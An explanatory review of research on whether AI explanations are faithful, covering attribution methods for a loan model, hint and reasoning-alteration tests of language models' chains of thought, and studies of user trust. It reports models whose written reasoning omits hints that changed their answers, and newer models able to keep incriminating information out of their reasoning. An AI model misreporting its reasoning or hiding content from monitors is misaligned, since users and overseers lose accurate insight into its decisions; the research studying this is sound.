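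In the loan model, if we compare the denied applicant, who has all three features, with an approved applicant who has none, the short job history gets 0.2 of the gap. If we instead compare her with an approved applicant who has a short job history and scores 0.3, the job history gets nothing. The second comparison is better for someone who wants to know what prevented approval, because a short job history alone doesn't prevent it.

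The legal case for using a reference near the threshold is weaker than the practical one. The official interpretation also accepts comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those the lender turned down.

Dividing joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5.

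| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and credit enquiries. If the high use of credit was a reporting error, the applicant has no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower her score more than correcting either listed factor.

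Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. In the loan model, it assigns no effect to either record of the missed payment. Even in the example above, the top two factors would be short credit history and high use of credit, and improving both lowers the score by only 4. An applicant who could improve two factors would do best to improve late payments and either one of those, which lowers the score by 7, but neither ranking would produce a notice listing such a pair.

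The bank's method avoids counting the same joint effect twice, which is a good reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. The regulation doesn't define the term that way, and the aim of helping applicants find errors and improve is partly a reason to read it differently. Shanklin and colleagues leave open both this choice and the justification for using a correlation.

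### What to specify before reporting a score

An auditor who reports only that an explanation scored 0.8 for faithfulness has left out most of what a reader needs. Before calculating anything, the auditor should write down:

- The claim under test and who will rely on it. "These features are enough for a denial" and "the denial depends on these features" are different claims.
- The comparisons, including the reference profile, the features that change together and what replaces them. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness only relative to a stated set of changes, and require the model's training to have prepared it for inputs changed in that way.
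- The response that counts as a success, and how large an error is acceptable.
- The way of combining results. Tomsett and colleagues found that averages concealed large differences between images, so the spread belongs in the report too.
- The people or cases covered. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that faithfulness depends on the data, so a score from one population may need recalculating for another.
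- Evidence that the measure works, such as whether it can distinguish the explanation from random numbers or detect a planted error.

Sarpong and Commey advise using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible as long as the measures test the stated claim. Averaging sufficiency with comprehensiveness would only mix scores for two different properties.

For the loan model, an auditor might allow an error of 0.05 and test the claim that an attribution predicts what happens when the missed payment is removed from both records. For the denied applicant, SHAP passes because it predicts the fall of 0.6 exactly, while the letter that swaps the weights fails because it predicts 0.2. If the claim is about clearing only the credit file, SHAP fails too, because its prediction is off by 0.3.

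Averaging the auditor's results could hide that failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have the missed payment in both records, and SHAP is exactly right about the effect of clearing the credit file for everyone else. Its average error across the 1,000 applicants is 0.006, well within the limit, but it misleads all 20.

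## When language models explain themselves

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a chatbot that reads each application and answers "approve" or "deny". When a loan officer asks why it denied an applicant, the chatbot writes a clear paragraph about the applicant's missed payment. This paragraph is a self-explanation, a language model's account, in words, of its own answer. The officer no longer has a formula to check the explanation against.

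Self-explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful. Language models learn from human writing, which contains sensible reasons for almost any decision, so they can write a fluent explanation regardless of how they reached the answer. Developers then train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. The raters can tell whether an explanation sounds right but not whether it matches the computation, so this training rewards plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process.

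*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

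*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' self-explanations were fluent and took little computation, but they were relatively weak in faithfulness. Post hoc methods were substantially more reliable but took far more computation. As a compromise, the study's own tool uses the self-explanation to guide a post hoc method's search.

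### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

An explanation that a user requests after a model answers can't have influenced the answer. Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues writing, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

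Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning written before the answer can have no effect on it, because the answer was already inevitable. An explanation written afterwards can still be accurate.

Sometimes a model's written steps can't be its whole computation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter without mentioning a correction, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

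### Planting a hint

Researchers can't compare a self-explanation with a known formula, but they can add something to the question and find out whether it changed the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to that option.
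4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

A bank could add "A senior colleague expects a denial" to an application. If the chatbot's answer changes from "approve" to "deny" and its explanation mentions only the missed payment, the explanation has left out the sentence that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Barez and colleagues report, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

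In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions they gave reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Young then assessed the reasoning in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an admission, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

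| Model | Admitted the hint, word search and panel | Admitted the hint, single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The methods differed most when the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. The word search and panel found an admission in 97.3% of those cases, while the single judge found one in 53.9%. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for the answer.

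By the single judge's count, models were least open about a hint that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most open about a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). The number of parameters made little difference.

Young also searched the final replies, which are all that many users read, for words acknowledging the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so a short reply may not have explained anything.

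DeepSeek-R1's measured faithfulness varies so much with the details of the test that no single percentage describes it. Its admission rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of an admission, and possible updates to the model. In Cornish and Rogers's study, the same model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

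### What a missing hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, and warns against relying on hint tests alone. Nauta and colleagues draw the same distinction between correctness and completeness. The distinction is a weaker defence of these explanations than it seems, because the test keeps only cases in which the hint changed the answer.

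The hint test also has the opposite weakness, because a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not the hint changed its answer, would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this by measuring the correlation between two variables, I and M, over the whole dataset. For each question, I is 1 if the added text changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the text and 0 if it doesn't.

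Suppose a hint changes the answers to 40 questions out of 100:

| | Mentions among the 40 changed answers | Mentions among the 60 unchanged answers | Hint-test score | Correlation of I and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 | 15 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Second model | 40 | 57 | 100% | 0.14 |

The second model does better on the hint test, but its explanations barely indicate which answers the hint changed. The study also bases a training method on the same idea, in which the model is rewarded for mentioning the added text if and only if that text changed the answer.

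Models can also be unfaithful without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the same question with the rivers swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is probably not what produced the answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely.

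### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought while keeping the question the same. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried this on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, to see when the answer stopped changing. They also had another model insert a mistake into the reasoning, then let the chatbot continue from there.

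One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own four or more. The right answer is 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the 24% in its written steps was changed to 20%, the chatbot calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on those steps.

This dependence varied enormously between tasks. In the table, a higher score means that cutting or corrupting the reasoning changed more answers.

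| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the chatbot hardly needed or used the reasoning. The results on logic questions are stranger, since the reasoning changed many answers without making them noticeably more accurate. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They suggest that a model relies more on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that supports this, including studies in which reasoning tended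 to be faithful when the model needed it and another in which models kept writing long after their answer was settled.

They also tested whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, though Barez and colleagues cite a later experiment in which models trained to use dots did solve more problems with them. Another test paraphrased the reasoning, in case its exact wording carried information in a code that people can't read. This made little difference to accuracy.

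If a model gives the same answer after its explanation is edited, the result is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from an explanation of why √144 is 12. The model may have ignored that step, or it may have used the step when it was present and reached the answer another way after it was deleted. A changed answer is clearer evidence that the model used the text, but the text may still omit other influences on the answer.

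### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object to this whole family of tests. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their argument that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. The hint test, for instance, compares two answers and a written explanation. A chatbot could pass because the same training made its answers and explanations consistent, even if its computation was quite different from what it described.

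The critics are right that a pass shows only consistency, but a failure is still informative. If the explanation given to an applicant leaves out the remark that reversed the decision, it has misled her, and we can establish that without looking inside the network. When an explanation passes, how much the objection matters depends on the reader. An applicant mostly needs to know how the chatbot's answer would change if her circumstances did, so consistency is close to what she wants. A developer trying to find the part of the network that went wrong needs more than consistency.

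Their own proposal is to compare the parts of the input that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. This assumes that a faithful explanation depends on the same parts as the answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* raises another, more practical difficulty. Asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the request may change the behavior the researcher wants to explain.

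### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. Its principle is that a faithful explanation should help readers predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if an explanation gives age as the reason for a diagnosis, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

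Their test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case and its answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the new case.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation in front of it.
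5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score, which they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, so NSG is 0.28.

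Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. They also counted how many explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Highly misleading |
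|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%.

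GPT-5.2 gave one misleading explanation in an imagined accident where a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions of its choices there less accurate. In income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did, so they did not mainly hide social bias.

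In reply to the pessimistic results, Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models are seldom misled by the hints. Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues also argue that tests designed to catch failures don't measure what explanations reveal the rest of the time.

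The first reply is only partly convincing. In Young's tests, published a month later, the hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, though none of the 12 models was among the strongest commercial ones. The second reply is better, because an explanation can omit a planted hint and still reveal a good deal about how the model treats ordinary cases. Both sets of results can therefore be true.

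It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, NSG was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the other model's. A model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model that knew only the question and the answer still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Presumably most of the useful content was the kind of reason that any capable model would give for that answer.

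The observers were also language models, not people. Without explanations, they predicted too often that a small change in the case would change the answer. Explanations roughly halved this error. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Mayne and colleagues note that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

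### Why written reasoning is not automatically an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Their main reason is that a language model processes information in many places at once, while a text has to present one step after another. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the fact, recognise a multiple of 8 and calculate the result in parallel. A written explanation will usually describe only one of these routes, which may not be the one that most influenced the answer.

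One analysis found that many researchers overlook the fact that a model's chain of thought may not match how it reached its answer. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way of making a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

The argument shows that a chain of thought will normally be incomplete, but not that it must be false. Barez and colleagues don't demand that the text match the computation step for step, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence on parallel routes comes from small models. Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the usual one because it requires the reasoning to be sound as well as accurate about the model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a model that adds up wrongly and reports the same wrong sum is faithful.

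Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. They want researchers to keep using chains of thought, which often improve answers and help people follow them, but to verify the chains before relying on them as explanations. Mayne and colleagues' results support this checking, since between 5% and 15% of the explanations they tested were highly misleading.

### The newest models

Published results for the latest models are patchy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic scores its models for "unfaithful thinking", and its recent system cards, including the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, consistently report some, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful in some situations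 than an earlier model's. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible and informative, but doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. If Lanham and colleagues were right that models rely on written reasoning mainly when they need it, this ability would make the model's reasoning text a poorer guide to how it reaches its answers.

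Some new models can also control what their reasoning shows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested in this respect. Google DeepMind found no increase in this ability from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. The ability gives people who rely on written reasoning to oversee AI agents another reason to check that reasoning, though having it doesn't make a model's explanation unfaithful.

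Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a set of tests for each major model because no single test catches every fault. Hints can reveal reasons made up after the fact, alterations can reveal text that the model doesn't depend on, and paraphrases can reveal coded content. No leading developer yet reports the full set, and those that test faithfulness do so in different ways. Mayne and colleagues compared 18 models using a common method, but the newest were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The published figures therefore can't show which of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon explains its answers most faithfully.

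## When unfaithful explanations lower trust

Companies often add explanations to an AI system in the hope that people will trust it more. Unfaithful explanations could have the opposite effect. Martens and colleagues warn that they can cause "misplaced distrust", so that people doubt good outputs and don't adopt systems that would have helped them. They offer no experiment to support this, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

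1. An explanation leads someone to expect something of the model.
2. The model does something else.
3. The person notices.
4. They blame the explanation, the model or the company that provides it.
5. They trust whatever they blame less than before.

The denied loan applicant's letter wrongly gives her credit file as the only reason for the denial. She clears the file and reapplies, expecting a score of 0.3, but gets 0.9 again. She may decide that the letter was wrong, that the model is broken or that the bank is dishonest, and she will probably be slower to believe the bank's next letter.

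An unfaithful explanation doesn't lower trust unless something reveals the fault. If the applicant never reapplies, she never finds out that the bank's letter misstated the reasons for her denial. If she reapplies a year later, when her finances have changed in other ways, she may not connect the second denial with the first letter. Even if she discovers the fault, she may have had little trust left to lose after the first denial.

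### What it means to trust a model

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust relative to a contract, which is something specific that people expect the model to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they think it is trustworthy and accept being vulnerable to its actions. A person can therefore trust a model that isn't trustworthy, or not trust one that is. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness, and notes that people can perceive the same system differently.

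Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. In principle, this can be tested by changing how well the model can keep the contract and seeing whether the person's trust changes too. Suppose one loan officer trusts the loan model because she has followed what happened to her last 200 borrowers. If the model got worse, her trust would fall, so her trust is warranted. A colleague trusts the model because its letters are well written. He would still trust it if the bank made the model worse and left the letters alone, so his trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

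Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. The bank in effect promises that its model predicts defaults well and that its letters give the real reasons. Swapping the weights in the letter breaks only the second promise. An officer who discovers the swap is right to distrust the letters, but it would be unwarranted for her to distrust the model's predictions, which are as accurate as before.

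But if she had trusted the predictions only because of the letters, she now has no reason to trust them, and it is sensible to stop until she finds one. So a fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful, and an experiment that reports one has to show what people stopped trusting and whether they were right to stop.

### Random highlights on tweets

For a long time, researchers rarely tested how faithfulness affects trust. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019, and only two varied how faithful the explanations were.

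*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment that recruited 327 people online and got valid responses from 286. Participants imagined that they ran a company's social media page and had to find offensive tweets. They labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled 15 that they were told were "very similar", with a classifier's verdict next to each. The two sets were identical, so the researchers could see when someone changed a label after seeing the classifier's verdict.

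The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels. Each participant saw one classifier with one type of explanation: four highlighted words that the classifier had relied on, four words highlighted at random, or no highlights. This made nine groups of about 32 people each.

The researchers also used a preservation check, keeping only the four highlighted words, to test whether the two kinds of highlights differed in faithfulness. The classifier's output stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% with the random ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the random words carried some information.

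Participants then filled in a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The table gives the average scores, where higher means more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights lowered trust more than faithful ones only for the classifier that was right 76% of the time. For the best classifier, faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones, and for the worst, the highlights made no real difference. Accuracy mattered more than explanations, since people trusted more accurate classifiers more regardless of the highlights.

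Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as a person would. Even faithful highlights violate that expectation because they reflect statistical patterns, so they can lower trust in a classifier that otherwise seems to work. People who saw the 76% accurate classifier make three or four mistakes may have paid more attention to the highlights. Faithful highlights gave them some idea of what had gone wrong, while random ones gave them nonsense on top of the mistakes. This account fits the scores, but the researchers didn't measure what people expected.

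They also measured trust by what people did. They counted it as trust when someone gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one, and as mistrust when someone who had agreed with a wrong label switched to the correct one. Each figure is the number of times people made that change, as a share of the times they could have made it.

| Classifier's accuracy | Change of label | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
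|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | To the classifier's wrong label (trust) | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 97% | Away from the classifier's wrong label (mistrust) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 76% | To the classifier's wrong label (trust) | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 76% | Away from the classifier's wrong label (mistrust) | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| 3% | To the classifier's wrong label (trust) | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| 3% | Away from the classifier's wrong label (mistrust) | 11% | 10% | 4% |

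With the 76% classifier, random highlights roughly doubled mistrust compared with faithful ones, which agrees with the questionnaire, but they didn't reduce trust. According to the paper's text, faithful highlights produced the most trust here, but the figures in its table are 12% for faithful highlights and 13% for random ones.

For the best classifier, people's behaviour contradicted their questionnaire answers. People who saw no highlights said they trusted it most but were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong, and people who saw faithful highlights were the most likely. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was 97% accurate and each person saw only 15 tweets, which gave them at most about one mistake to follow. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want further research to validate the measure.

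The main difficulty is that random words are implausible as well as unfaithful. If the highlights on an insulting tweet fall on "the", "on" and "today", people don't need to know how the classifier works to see that they make no sense. The drop from 2.6 to 2.2 could therefore be a reaction to how implausible the highlights were. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed highlights that looked sensible but were unfaithful, such as the insults in a tweet that the classifier had flagged for some other reason. They say future research should test whether people accept such explanations.

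### Unfaithful explanations that are not nonsense

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, came closer to this in a follow-up with 30 people. A model predicted students' grades from features such as study time, absences and past failures. The researchers ranked the features by how much they mattered to the model, then edited LIME and SHAP explanations by hand so that some matched the ranking and others differed substantially from it. An explanation that overweights study time and underweights past failures is wrong, but not obviously so.

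People's stated trust didn't differ significantly whether they saw faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. Wang and colleagues also used a behavioural measure, the share of appropriate decisions people made when predicting grades themselves. People did better on this measure with either kind of explanation than with none, and the two kinds didn't differ significantly. The measure seems closer to task success than to trust.

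The study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, its result is what we would expect if people react to how an explanation looks and can't tell whether it is faithful.

Another experiment, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), varied how sensible the explanations looked. Sixty students saw 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw highlights on distinctive features such as ears, snouts and paws, others saw highlights on the background or on vague patches of fur, and the rest saw none. The students then predicted whether the system would classify each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

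Students who had seen the meaningless highlights underestimated the system. They predicted significantly more mistakes on the new pictures than either of the other groups, and their percentage estimates were significantly lower than those of the group without highlights. Students who had seen sensible highlights didn't rate the system higher than those who had seen none.

The experiment measured perceived accuracy, which Nourani and colleagues expect to affect trust, but not trust itself. It also could not test faithfulness, because the researchers drew the highlights by hand and there was no real classifier for them to match. Nourani and colleagues stress that a highlight people find meaningless may describe a model accurately, as the highlighted snow did for the husky classifier.

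This makes Papenmeier and colleagues' result harder to use to support the erosion argument. If meaningless highlights alone lower people's opinion of a system, a faithful explanation of a strange model should lower it about as much, and a company that only wanted to protect trust would do better to make its explanations plausible.

### Telling people that an explanation is unfaithful

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated the two causes by printing a faithfulness score beside each explanation. They taught 22 computer science students and 22 doctors how to read the score. It actually measured fidelity on slightly altered copies of the input, but participants learned to treat it as a measure of faithfulness.

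Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to recommend image classifiers. For each task they saw four pictures, each supposedly from a different model with 97% accuracy. The highlights were either in a sensible place or not, and the score was either very high (e.g. 0.95) or very low (e.g. 0.05). Participants answered on a scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2).

One of the three tasks was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students the difference but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. Another task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught neither group, so the doctors were the experts. The third was to tell monarchs from viceroy butterflies, and the researchers taught both groups how to do it.

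The table gives the average difference in trust for the two tasks with laypeople. An asterisk marks results that the researchers report as significant.

| Group | Effect of sensible highlights, high score | Effect of sensible highlights, low score | Effect of a high score, sensible highlights | Effect of a high score, other highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, laypeople (doctors) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
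| Butterfly sex, experts (students) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, laypeople (students) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, experts (doctors) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with what they know, and laypeople on whether it is faithful. The evidence on experts is fairly strong. When the researchers taught both groups to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, both followed the highlights and largely ignored the faithfulness score, or "F value". One doctor wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats".

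The conclusion about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of their four faithfulness comparisons was significant, and neither of the two in the X-ray task was. In that task, the score had its largest effect among the doctors, at 0.82, compared with 0.32 for the students. The doctors' effect wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, but it doesn't fit a neat division between experts and laypeople.

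The paper also gives the wrong significance threshold. It reports 0.05 divided by 36 tests as 0.0001, but the correct value is about 0.0014. The laypeople's one significant result (p = 0.00077) and three of the experts' results pass the correct threshold but not the printed one.

Participants in this experiment could see from the score that an explanation was unfaithful, so the results show what happens after people learn this, but not whether they would have found out for themselves. Even with the score, experts who saw sensible highlights lowered their trust by only 0.50 or 0.82 on a scale from −2 to 2. These experts are the people a plausible but unfaithful explanation is most likely to mislead.

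It is not clear that their trust should have fallen further. A score of 0.05 means the highlights are worthless as evidence about the model, so a careful participant would ignore them and rely on the stated accuracy of 97%, rather than reject the model because the explanation was bad.

### Violated expectations

Unlike the experiments above, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) measured what people expected. In the study, 218 people rated six job applicants from their CVs, with help from an algorithm that scored each applicant's suitability. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each score came about. After each applicant, participants reported on five-point scales whether they had expected the score and how much they trusted the algorithm.

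Inaccurate scores raised the average for violated expectations from 2.74 to 3.36 and lowered trust from 2.97 to 2.53. In a statistical analysis, violated expectations accounted for all of the fall in trust but less than half of the change in behaviour. Participants' ratings were about 12.3 points further from the algorithm's when it was inaccurate, and violated expectations explained 5.3 of those points. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a later study by Papenmeier and others (2022) among further evidence that trust and behaviour don't always go together.

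This supports the step from a violated expectation to lower trust, but the researchers controlled how accurate the scores were, not what people expected. Participants also answered the questions about expectations and trust together, so someone who disliked a score might have marked it down on both. Finally, the researchers had registered a different analysis in advance, with perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and they say that they changed it while writing the paper.

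More importantly, people's expectations were violated by the scores, not by the explanations. The bar charts for inaccurate scores were skewed in the same direction as the scores, so they may well have explained a bad algorithm faithfully. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong negative influence, although the CV showed an above-average grade, and participants could have noticed this by comparing the two. But the charts didn't make the scores violate people's expectations any more strongly, and participants who had charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't.

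Hunsicker and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted a credit-scoring system less after it refused them credit. This makes the effect of a bad denial letter harder to measure, because the denial itself may already have lowered the applicant's trust.

### Whether people notice

People can notice that a model doesn't behave as its explanation implied only if they have read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study of decision support in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and didn't always consider them in detail. An applicant who only glances at her denial letter forms no definite expectation about what clearing her credit file would do, so if she clears it and nothing changes, she has no particular reason to blame the letter.

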